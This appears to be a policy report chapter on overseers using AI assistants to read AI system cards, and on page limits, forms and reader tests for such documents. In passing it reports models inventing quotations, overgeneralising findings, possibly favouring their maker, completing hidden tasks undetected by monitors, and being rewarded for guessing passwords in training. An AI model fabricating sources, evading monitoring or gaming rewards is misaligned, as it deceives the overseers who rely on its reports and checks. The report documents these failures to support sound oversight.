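*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) gave eight models 100 questions about scientific papers. The models had to support their answers with quotations, and software searched the papers for the quoted words. The models had little trouble with simple factual questions, such as a study's sample size, but more with questions that needed evidence from several sections. The best model cited 96% of the sections it needed, and the worst cited 54%. An assistant reading a system card could similarly find a test score and miss the qualification 60 pages later.

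Depending on the model, the software could not find 16% to 30% of the quotations, even after allowing for errors in converting PDFs to text. When a question had a false premise, such as asking about the placebo group in a study that had none, 13% to 52% of the answers included at least one quotation that was not in the paper. An overseer who asks where a card describes an independent safety test that never took place could get a convincing but false answer.

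Newer tools quote more accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues gave three of them the same 102 articles mentioning a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article, including a quotation and its page number.

| Tool | Quotations that matched the article word for word | Matching quotations on the page given | Passing mentions treated as substantial |
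|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100 of 100 | 100 | 66 of 84 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 101 of 101 | 98 | 34 of 84 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 94 of 101 | 42 | 65 of 84 |

Because every quotation had its own row, the researchers could check them all with a script. They had to check the quotations in the tools' essays by hand. NotebookLM used only two quotations in its essay and cited both incorrectly. It gave the wrong page for one and attributed the other to an article when it came from a referee's comment on that article.

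All three tools identified the 18 articles that discussed the weather pattern in depth, but they often misclassified passing mentions as discussions. An AI assistant could similarly quote a developer accurately but present a mere mention of a safeguard as evidence that the safeguard works.

Missing a relevant passage is more dangerous than returning an irrelevant one, because an overseer can discard an irrelevant passage but may never notice that one is missing. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes software that found 91% of the passages relevant to a set of scientific claims, although an annotator judged only about half of what it returned to be relevant evidence. The 91% may be too high because the annotator started from the software's own suggestions.

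### Summarising

The best-known evidence on AI summaries is about older models. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It counted a summary as too broad if it dropped a limit on who the result applied to, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation that the original did not make.

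AI summaries can overgeneralise research findings. For example, one trial found that a diabetes drug at two weekly doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". Across different prompts, three of the newer models, including LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

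Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation.

Some of these errors are minor, such as changing "reduced" to "reduces". Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. But a newer paper, *Generics in science communication* (2026), reports that models rated sweeping scientific conclusions higher than both experts and laypeople did, which might explain why models write so many of them.

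*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent, so an overseer could mistake smooth writing for accuracy.

The most recent test suggests that more capable models will not automatically fix this. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions that were new. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it was right 98% of the time, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said plainly that the question was still open. The rest mostly hedged, describing earlier work as having largely answered the question. Across 22 models, the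 more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no answers but had a larger gap between those and their ordinary answers.

Zyskind's task is different from reading a system card, but the result suggests that an overseer should ask a narrow question separately instead of inferring the answer from a long summary. In the same study, the models' answers included 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

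The overseer should also give the assistant the whole document. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a model to rate the strength of claims in journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections. An assistant that read only the four-page summary of the Fable 5.1 card would report that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and miss the doubt Anthropic expresses on page 15.

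### Judging the evidence

*DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited paper supported a claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 out of 100 when the evidence was always sufficient to decide, but 81 when "not enough information" was also a possible answer. Access to the full papers raised the lower score only to 82. Overseers often need to answer "not enough information". METR, for instance, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in May but found the evidence inadequate.

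*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is more encouraging. Experts and four models filled in the same questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. GPT-5's answers agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the models were weakest at judging research methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. Google's two models too often accepted that a paper had met a criterion for showing that the virus causes cancer.

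Two studies looked at policy documents and compliance, which are closer to an overseer's work. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a model scored how closely AI safety policies resembled one another, and its scores were one to two points away from human scores on a five-point scale. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) reported better results for software that compares a structured model card with several laws. At least 87% of the software's scores were within one point of the experts' scores. But one point could be the difference between complying and not complying, so neither result justifies letting software decide whether a developer complies.

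### What regulators do

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant that helps its staff read, write and summarise. According to Regulatory Focus, officials said that month that they had taken critical steps to stop it from *hallucinating*, or inventing facts. In July, three current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

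FDA commissioner Marty Makary conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate" but said other models were no different. Gizmodo also quotes an FDA spokesman who objected to how CNN's report presented the agency's information. Anonymous complaints cannot establish how often Elsa makes mistakes, and *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some staff found it accurate and helpful.

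In spring 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, with better search across large collections of documents. It also began connecting Elsa to a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analysis, as well as how staff use its output. But the announcement gives no error rate and does not explain how staff find time for so much checking when the tool is meant to save them time. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that by July, turnover among senior officials had made the future of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

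There is little public information about whether AI regulators use similar assistants. The EU's AI Office has a reason to use one because its safety staff is small. It would need a system that keeps developers' unpublished submissions confidential. The FDA says Elsa does not train on the data companies submit.

### Claims that software can read

Developers could make an assistant's work easier by publishing each risk-relevant claim as a record with fixed fields. Mamirov and colleagues, whose software scored the documentation of 50 models for under three dollars, recommend JSON, a common format for exchanging data. A record for one of Anthropic's verdicts might look like this:

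```json
{
  "claim": "Misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe",
  "model": "Claude Mythos 5.1",
  "verdict": "low risk",
  "previous_verdict": "very low risk (Claude Mythos 5)",
  "contrary_evidence": "Hidden tasks completed undetected: 22% in one setting",
  "evidence_pages": ["42-44", "90-97"],
  "full_argument": "Risk Report, August 2026",
  "record_version": 1,
  "date": "2026-09-01"
}
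```

Software could put every developer's records on misalignment side by side, or alert an overseer whenever a verdict changed. Such alerts would be useful because developers often do not clearly disclose changes to their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when they will test, protect or withhold a model. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks with help from a Claude-based agent. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. The share not clearly identified was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for changes that strengthened one. California requires large developers to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list every change.

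The agent was better at tracing changes than at judging disclosure. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, including the most doubtful ones. Zhu corrected the agent's description of how a commitment had changed in only four entries, but corrected its judgement of whether the developer had disclosed the change in 56. No one else coded the data independently, so the percentages depend a good deal on Zhu's judgement.

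Fixed fields lose nuance. For example, the record includes the 22% figure but not the test conditions that make it look less worrying. A notes field could describe those conditions, but software would probably not use it. Software would also not detect a change in what a verdict means, such as Anthropic's narrowing of CB-2, unless the record included the definition. A verdict such as "low" may also mean different things to different developers.

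Records would also take authors more time. The 12 practitioners who tried Yang and colleagues' structured card needed 28 minutes on average, and a system card for a leading model has far more claims and evidence. The developer would have to update every record with each new version and keep it consistent with the text. Generating the printed claim table from the records would avoid some mismatches, because authors would write each verdict only once.

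If developers do not publish records, overseers can have an AI assistant create them, but they should note which model they used. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), AI agents filled in a table of claims from other papers. Readers can check each entry against its source, but they cannot repeat the extraction because the researchers did not record the exact model.

### Using the developer's own model

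An overseer who asks Claude about Anthropic's system card is relying on a product of the company they are overseeing. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries because models tend to favour text like their own. In Imran and Solanky's test, a Gemini model graded every answer and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a perfect score for factual accuracy. The test doesn't show whether that score reflects bias or good work.

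Neither study examined how a model assesses its maker's safety claims. Claude did criticise Anthropic for redacting an incident from its August risk report, so a model won't necessarily favour its maker. Still, an overseer can easily guard against such bias by using another company's model. A developer could also write a submission to suit automated readers, so a person should read the most important passages.

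### A procedure for one hour

Nobody has tested the following procedure with overseers, but each step guards against an error found in the studies above.

1. **Choose the questions (5 minutes).** Write down the decision and the two or three claims it depends on. Give the assistant the full document, including any appendices.
2. **Ask for passages (10 minutes).** For each claim, request a table of exact quotations with PDF page numbers. Ask separately for passages that limit or contradict the claim, and tell the assistant to write "not found" if there are none.
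3. **Check the quotations (10 minutes).** Search the document for each one and discard any that do not appear. Then look through the table of contents for relevant sections that the assistant did not cite.
4. **Read the pages (20 minutes).** Read what comes before and after the most important quotations, including definitions and footnotes.
5. **Get a second opinion (5 minutes).** In a new session, preferably with another company's model, paste in the claim and the passages. Ask whether they support the claim, contradict it or do not provide enough information. If the answer is unexpected, reread the passages.
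6. **Decide (10 minutes).** Write the judgement without the assistant, citing only pages you have read, and list what the developer still has to explain.

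## Can rules on length, format and testing make documents usable?

A careful reading procedure cannot help an overseer much if the developer's document is confusing. Regulators in other fields have limited page counts, prescribed forms and required companies to test documents on readers. The evidence is best for reader tests, although researchers have mostly tried them on documents far shorter than a system card.

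### Page limits on environmental reviews

A US federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it builds or approves a project that could significantly affect the environment, such as a pipeline. From 1978, government rules called for these statements to be normally under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex projects. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 statements. The final versions averaged 661 pages, and only 7% had 150 pages or fewer. Four statements about a communications network for emergency services averaged 5,654 pages.

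Those counts somewhat overstate the problem, because they include lists of preparers and other material that doesn't count toward the limit. Without that material, the statements from 2018 averaged 489 pages, and 51% had 300 pages or fewer.

Congress put the limits into law in 2023, taking them from 2020 regulations that the Council has since withdrawn (Department of the Interior, 2026). Citations and appendices do not count toward the limits (Beveridge & Diamond, *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison*, 2025). NASA's own rule, *Page limits*, also exempts maps, graphs and tables. *EPA EIS Review Proposal Tightens Oversight* (Jones, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the same limits for its own statements, with a two-year deadline in most cases. The proposal was not yet final in early September.

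The law seems to have had some effect. The environmental group Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2026) found a real but modest reduction in the length of statements about energy projects, though 35% of them still exceed 300 pages. In 2018, 49% of statements about all kinds of project exceeded that length, but energy projects may differ from the rest.

Agencies may also have moved text into appendices. Even before the law, the appendices to final statements averaged 1,042 pages, more than the statements themselves. Some of those pages are public comments on earlier drafts, which few readers need. CATF did not measure appendices, so its figures cannot show whether agencies now write less or have only moved text there. It also did not measure the quality of the statements.

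Agencies have a strong reason to keep the text somewhere, even under a page limit. Bagley (2026) concludes in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* that most of the cost of the permitting system comes from steps agencies and project developers take to avoid losing in court. An official who fears that a judge will ask why a study is missing will not cut it to save pages. An AI developer that expects lawsuits or fines has a similar motive to disclose everything and worry less about whether anyone can find it.

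A 150-page limit would not affect OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which has 60-odd pages, but Anthropic would have to cut or move more than 50 pages of its Fable 5.1 card. The account of training exercises that rewarded guessing passwords, on pages 100 to 102, might well move to an appendix. Limiting only the summary would do less harm, because a developer could shorten the summary without removing any evidence from the card.

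Agencies can also shorten a statement by relying on an earlier one. In a *tiered* review, an agency refers to a broad review it has already finished and covers only what is specific to the new project. CATF's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) reports that the median tiered statement took less time than the median standard one. However, agencies may choose tiering for simpler projects, which would be faster anyway. The report also finds that tiered reviews are rare for low-carbon energy. AI developers do something similar when a card refers to a risk report. As with Boeing's documents, the danger is that readers may not know which old conclusions still hold.

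### Two-page summaries for investors

Public companies in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's share markets, tried to make these sections shorter and easier to read. Its rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires any company whose risk section is longer than 15 pages to summarise the "principal factors" near the front of the report, in no more than two pages of bullets or numbered points.

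Deloitte and USC's *Limited adoption of amended SEC risk factor disclosure rules* (2021) examined the first reports that 439 S&P 500 companies filed under the rule.

| What the SEC wanted or expected | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| Shorter risk sections | 79% wrote longer ones; the average rose from about 12 pages to about 13 |
| Only risks that matter to investors | The average number of risks rose from 30.1 to 30.6 |
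| Summaries from about 40% of all US-listed companies | 19% of these large companies passed the 15-page mark |
| A short list in order of priority | Most copied all or most of their subheadings; 21 set priorities or listed fewer than half their risks |
| Related risks grouped under headings | More than 70 put between 20 and 47 risks under a single heading |

The pandemic gave companies more to write about, which explains some of the extra length. Even so, 32 companies cut their sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer, and only one of them included a summary. The SEC had predicted that some companies would shorten their sections to avoid writing a summary.

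Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) describe their own study of this behaviour in a letter to the SEC, *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K*. The companies that appeared to have shortened their sections for this reason were together worth more than $2.6 trillion in 2021. Companies were more likely to do it if they had a powerful chief lawyer or if the SEC had recently questioned them about other parts of their reports. The SEC had not explained what an adequate summary would contain, and Donelson and colleagues think companies saw writing one as a legal risk.

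They found no evidence that the summaries helped investors or that the cuts hurt them. Similarly, in an experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, an SEC-style summary did not change how 100 private investors judged a company's risk, but links between each risk and the related figures did.

An AI regulator could avoid the SEC's first mistake by requiring a summary of every card, so that developers gain nothing by stopping at page 15. The regulator should also define what the summary must contain, such as the finding that came closest to stopping the release. A company can satisfy a demand for "principal factors" by copying its subheadings, but copied subheadings would not identify that finding. A published example of an adequate summary might also reassure developers' lawyers.

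The EU has stricter rules for a *prospectus*, the document a company publishes when it offers shares or bonds to the public. The Prospectus Regulation of 2017 limited the summary to seven A4 pages and 15 risks. In the full document, companies had to sort risks into categories and put the most important first in each. A 2024 amendment limited share prospectuses to 300 pages, not counting the summary and any material the company incorporates by reference.

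Ranking its risks commits a company to a judgement that investors can later hold against it. But if companies rank risks only within categories they choose themselves, a company with eight categories can list eight different risks first. An AI developer could likewise put a mild problem at the top of a section on "societal impacts". To get a useful ranking, a regulator would have to ask for a single list across all risks. It should also measure how companies respond to the rule, as Deloitte and USC did, because even a sensible rule can produce copied subheadings.

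### Forms with fixed fields

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks every provider that signs its transparency chapter to keep a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's size, design, licence, intended uses and training data, and the computing and energy that went into it. It marks which answers are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for firms that build products on the model. Officials receive their part only on request.

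Providers of the most advanced models who sign the safety chapter also write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. In it, they describe how they identified and tested for serious risks and which safeguards they applied. They must justify their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are similar to the defeaters in a safety case. If providers write them precisely, an official will know which future test results should reopen the decision.

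The report is normally due by the day of release. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, or about three weeks, if it sends an interim version. That is nearly as long as readers waited for Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other overseers may get less information, because the Code calls for a public summary of the report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A legislator may therefore never see the conditions under which the developer's argument would no longer hold.

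The Code therefore makes providers easiest to compare on facts such as model size, which seldom determine whether a model is safe, and gives them much more freedom on the questions that do. Even where the safety chapter requires a justification, Martino Lena thinks providers have too much say over what counts as adequate.

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard divides each record of a public-sector algorithm into two tiers. In the first, a department briefly describes in plain language what the tool does and why staff use it. The second covers who is responsible for the tool, how people oversee its decisions, what data it uses, and its risks and safeguards. This lets members of the public stop after the first tier while specialists read on. The same format would suit an AI model, but the first tier would also need the developer's conclusion about each major risk.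 Otherwise, a reader who stopped there would learn what the model is for but not whether its developer had concerns about it.

Other authors have used this arrangement without being required to. Ziosi and coauthors divided their Carnegie study so that general readers can stop after the first part, while others can follow the main argument by reading the introductions to later chapters. Officials with detailed decisions to make can use the rest as a reference. California could ask for similar layers in developers' safety frameworks instead of choosing one level of detail for everyone.

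A poor template has a wider effect than a poor document because everyone has to use it. The EU prescribes a template for the leaflets in medicine boxes. Van Dijk, Patrício Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, report that people who worked with the template found it too restrictive in some respects. It took up space with facts most patients do not need, such as every available pack size.

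Regulators can reduce this danger by testing a template before they impose it. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) tested a redesigned medicine leaflet and found that it made information easier to locate. The grouping, order and wording of the headings all needed attention, and a heading that worked in one language could fail in another. An AI regulator could rearrange an existing card under two draft templates and see which one helps readers more.

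In 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, published draft recommendations to help companies decide which AI-related risks, impacts and opportunities to include in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace think companies should use standard topics and formats in such reporting, keep their methods and categories the same from year to year, publish on a predictable schedule, and make the information clear and accurate. Wallace works for the partnership and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so they have an interest in the project.

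Keeping categories the same would have helped readers of Anthropic's risk reports, who had to spot for themselves that the company had narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons. But the draft is mainly for reports about a company, and Allison-Hope and Wallace accept that system cards and incident reports have other purposes, so an overseer could not use it as a template for a system card.

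Martino Lena proposes a public list of developers' judgement calls, which she calls a *taxonomy*. It could follow the stages already in the Code, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would also have to enter the principle behind each choice, but could still decide as they liked. If most developers counted a model's refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities and one did not, the Office could ask that developer why. She thinks the Office could start without waiting for providers, because her own examples came from public documents.

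The proposal addresses a gap in ordinary forms, which can record a test score without recording how the developer decided what to count. It could still turn into box-ticking if lawyers answered every entry with "in line with industry practice". Developers might also copy one another's choices to avoid standing out, and the Office would then see agreement among developers who had not thought hard about those choices. The Office would have to send back empty answers, and it has little staff time for that.

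### How the EU tests medicine leaflets

Page limits and forms don't show whether anyone can use the finished document. Since 30 October 2005, EU law has required companies seeking approval for a new medicine to gather evidence of this by consulting patients about its leaflet, and to give regulators the results. Nearly all of them run a user test, and they have tested several thousand leaflets in the UK alone, according to *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial*.

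The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to test whether people can use a medicine's leaflet. An interviewer sees one participant at a time, for no more than 45 minutes, and asks 12 to 15 questions. The questions use different words from the leaflet and come in a different order, so that participants cannot just match phrases. Participants have to find each answer, explain it in their own words where appropriate, and say what they would do. The company tests the leaflet on ten people, revises it and repeats this until the results are satisfactory, then tests the final version on ten more.

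A leaflet passes if at least 90% of participants find each piece of information and at least 90% of those understand it. This means 81% of all participants (0.9 × 0.9) must both find and understand it, which the Commission translates as 16 people out of 20. The leaflet has to reach that mark on every question, rather than on average.

Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet*, show that a high average score can hide how few readers understood everything they were tested on. They revised the information sheet for a real leukaemia trial after testing it on members of the public, then randomly assigned 123 people to the original or revised version. Participants had to find and understand 21 facts. Those given the original sheet succeeded on 88% of all questions, but only 15% of them understood all 21 facts, compared with 66% of those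 given the revised sheet.

For example, only 18 of 55 readers of the original sheet found and understood the trial's aim, compared with 49 of 61 readers of the revised sheet. The researchers had removed only repetition, so the improvement came from wording and layout. But the sheet had 3,200 words, and participants received it at least a day in advance. A 200-page system card is more than twenty times as long, and a reporter on release day doesn't have that extra time.

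Evidence that the law improved leaflets across Europe is weaker. In the 2014 study, van Dijk and colleagues reported that people considered the leaflets written since 2005 clearer, but still often too complex, too long and printed too small. *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* found no improvement in readability between 2007 and 2013. That study relied on readability formulas, which mostly measure word and sentence length. Knapp and colleagues consider such formulas a partial guide at best, because a reader can fail to find a sentence even when it is short and simple.

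In 2017 the European Commission recommended changes to the guidelines (Mezher, 2017). Eight years later, a drug industry task force was still asking for shorter package leaflets (IATF, 2025). A leaflet can evidently pass its test and still be longer than people want, perhaps because test participants know there is an answer to find and keep looking when many patients at home would give up.

The leaflet rules also have gaps that an AI regulator could close from the start. Companies can run their own tests and have considerable freedom in choosing participants. *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets* (Pelizzari, 2024) describes this as a source of bias. Companies need to test a leaflet in only one language, and translators sometimes turn plain words back into formal ones. Regulators sometimes demand last-minute changes, and nobody tests the new text.

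### A reader test for a system card

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 works for people who have to approve AI systems inside their own organisations. It recruits twenty compliance officers who have not seen the card. Testing on professionals has a precedent in Hungary, where the medicines regulator, OGYÉI, encourages companies to test additional safety materials on health workers as well as patients.

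Each officer gets the full card and 45 minutes to answer ten questions. They can search the text but cannot use an AI assistant, since the regulator wants to test the card, not the assistant.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which biological or chemical weapons threshold does the developer treat the model as having crossed? | CB-1, help with known weapons |
| How sure is the developer of that? | Not fully; it assumes the worse case |
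| What is the strongest evidence that the model could replace rare weapons experts? | Generalists using it outscored a team of specialists |
| How often did the model complete hidden tasks undetected? | 22% of the time in one setting, or 13.9% when it could reason first |
| What did METR not set out to check? | Whether the model complied with any threshold |
| Who caught several recent incidents? | Outside evaluators, not the developer's own tests |
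| What was wrong with some of the training exercises? | They rewarded the model for guessing passwords |
| Who can use the less restricted version directly? | Only vetted people and organisations |
| Where is the full argument about misalignment? | In the August 2026 risk report |
| What would you ask the developer before approving the model? | Any question about an unresolved finding above |

The last question has no single right answer, so two people should score it without seeing each other's marks. It is there because the leaflet guideline also requires that readers can act on what they have understood.

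The regulator also plants one inconsistency in the test copies. The summary rates the risk from misalignment "very low", while the chapter keeps the real rating of "low". Anthropic made a similar mistake in its card for Fable 5, so the error is realistic. After the ten questions, the interviewer asks whether any statements in the card contradicted each other. The regulator labels every copy as test material and collects it afterwards to stop the false rating from spreading.

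Whether readers notice the planted error should not count towards a pass, because nobody knows how many careful readers would notice it even in a well-arranged card. The result is more useful for comparing two versions. If twelve readers notice the error when the summary gives page numbers and three notice it without them, page numbers are probably worth requiring.

A test with 20 readers gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 16 of them answer a question correctly, the rate among all such compliance officers could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). If 80 of 100 readers answer correctly, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

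The chance of passing a question depends as follows on how many compliance officers in general could answer it.

| Share of all compliance officers who could answer | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.6% |

A passage in which half of readers can't find the answer will almost certainly fail the test, but one in which 30% can't has about one chance in four of passing. Good cards can also fail. If 90% of officers could answer each of the ten questions, and results on different questions were independent, the card would still fail on at least one question 36% of the time. A regulator should therefore treat a failed question as a reason to rewrite and retest that passage, and should not block a release because 15 people found an answer instead of 16.

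### Cost, timing and writing to the test

The developer should pay for the test. If each officer receives $200 and an interviewer spends two hours on each session at $100 an hour, twenty sessions cost $8,000. Those rates are guesses, but even at five times the price, the test would cost little compared with the evaluations described in a leading model's card. A small team that publishes free models might struggle to pay, so the duty could apply only to large developers, as California's heaviest duties already do.

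Whoever pays for the test need not control it. Pelizzari wants independent organisations to test medicine leaflets. For a system card, the regulator or an outside auditor could recruit the readers, write the questions and publish the results for each question.

Finding time for reader testing is harder than paying for it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1. Knapp and colleagues took from March to May 2009 to test a much shorter document in three rounds and revise it twice. One interviewer could see twenty people in a week, but developers often finish their evaluations shortly before a release, and a late result can change the text that readers have just tested.

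Under the rules for medicines, a company can rely on tests of a similar leaflet if the two medicines belong to the same class and raise the same safety issues. It needs a new test for a new active substance or a particularly serious safety problem. An AI developer could similarly test the arrangement of its cards thoroughly once a year, using the card for an existing model. For each new release, it would test only the passages on changed verdicts and new risks. If there was no time for that, it could test the card in the week after release and record any correction in a dated changelog. The correction would come too late for the first news reports but in time for a legislator preparing a hearing.

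Developers would also learn to write for the test. If they knew the ten questions in advance, they could answer them on the first page and neglect everything else. That would be an improvement if the questions covered the facts overseers most need, but the questions might miss an important one. To discourage this, the regulator could draw most of the questions from a large public list after the developer had finished the text. Someone could read the whole card for its most worrying finding and write the other two or three questions.

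The leaflet guideline forbids trivial questions that only guarantee success, but it lets companies write the questions themselves. An independent question writer would have more reason than the company to ask about the passwords, and less reason to ask who can use the model.

A reader test can't check whether a document is true, whichever questions it includes, because participants get credit for accurately repeating a slanted claim. The clinicians who overrated cancer treatments after reading slanted abstracts would probably have passed a test on what those abstracts said.
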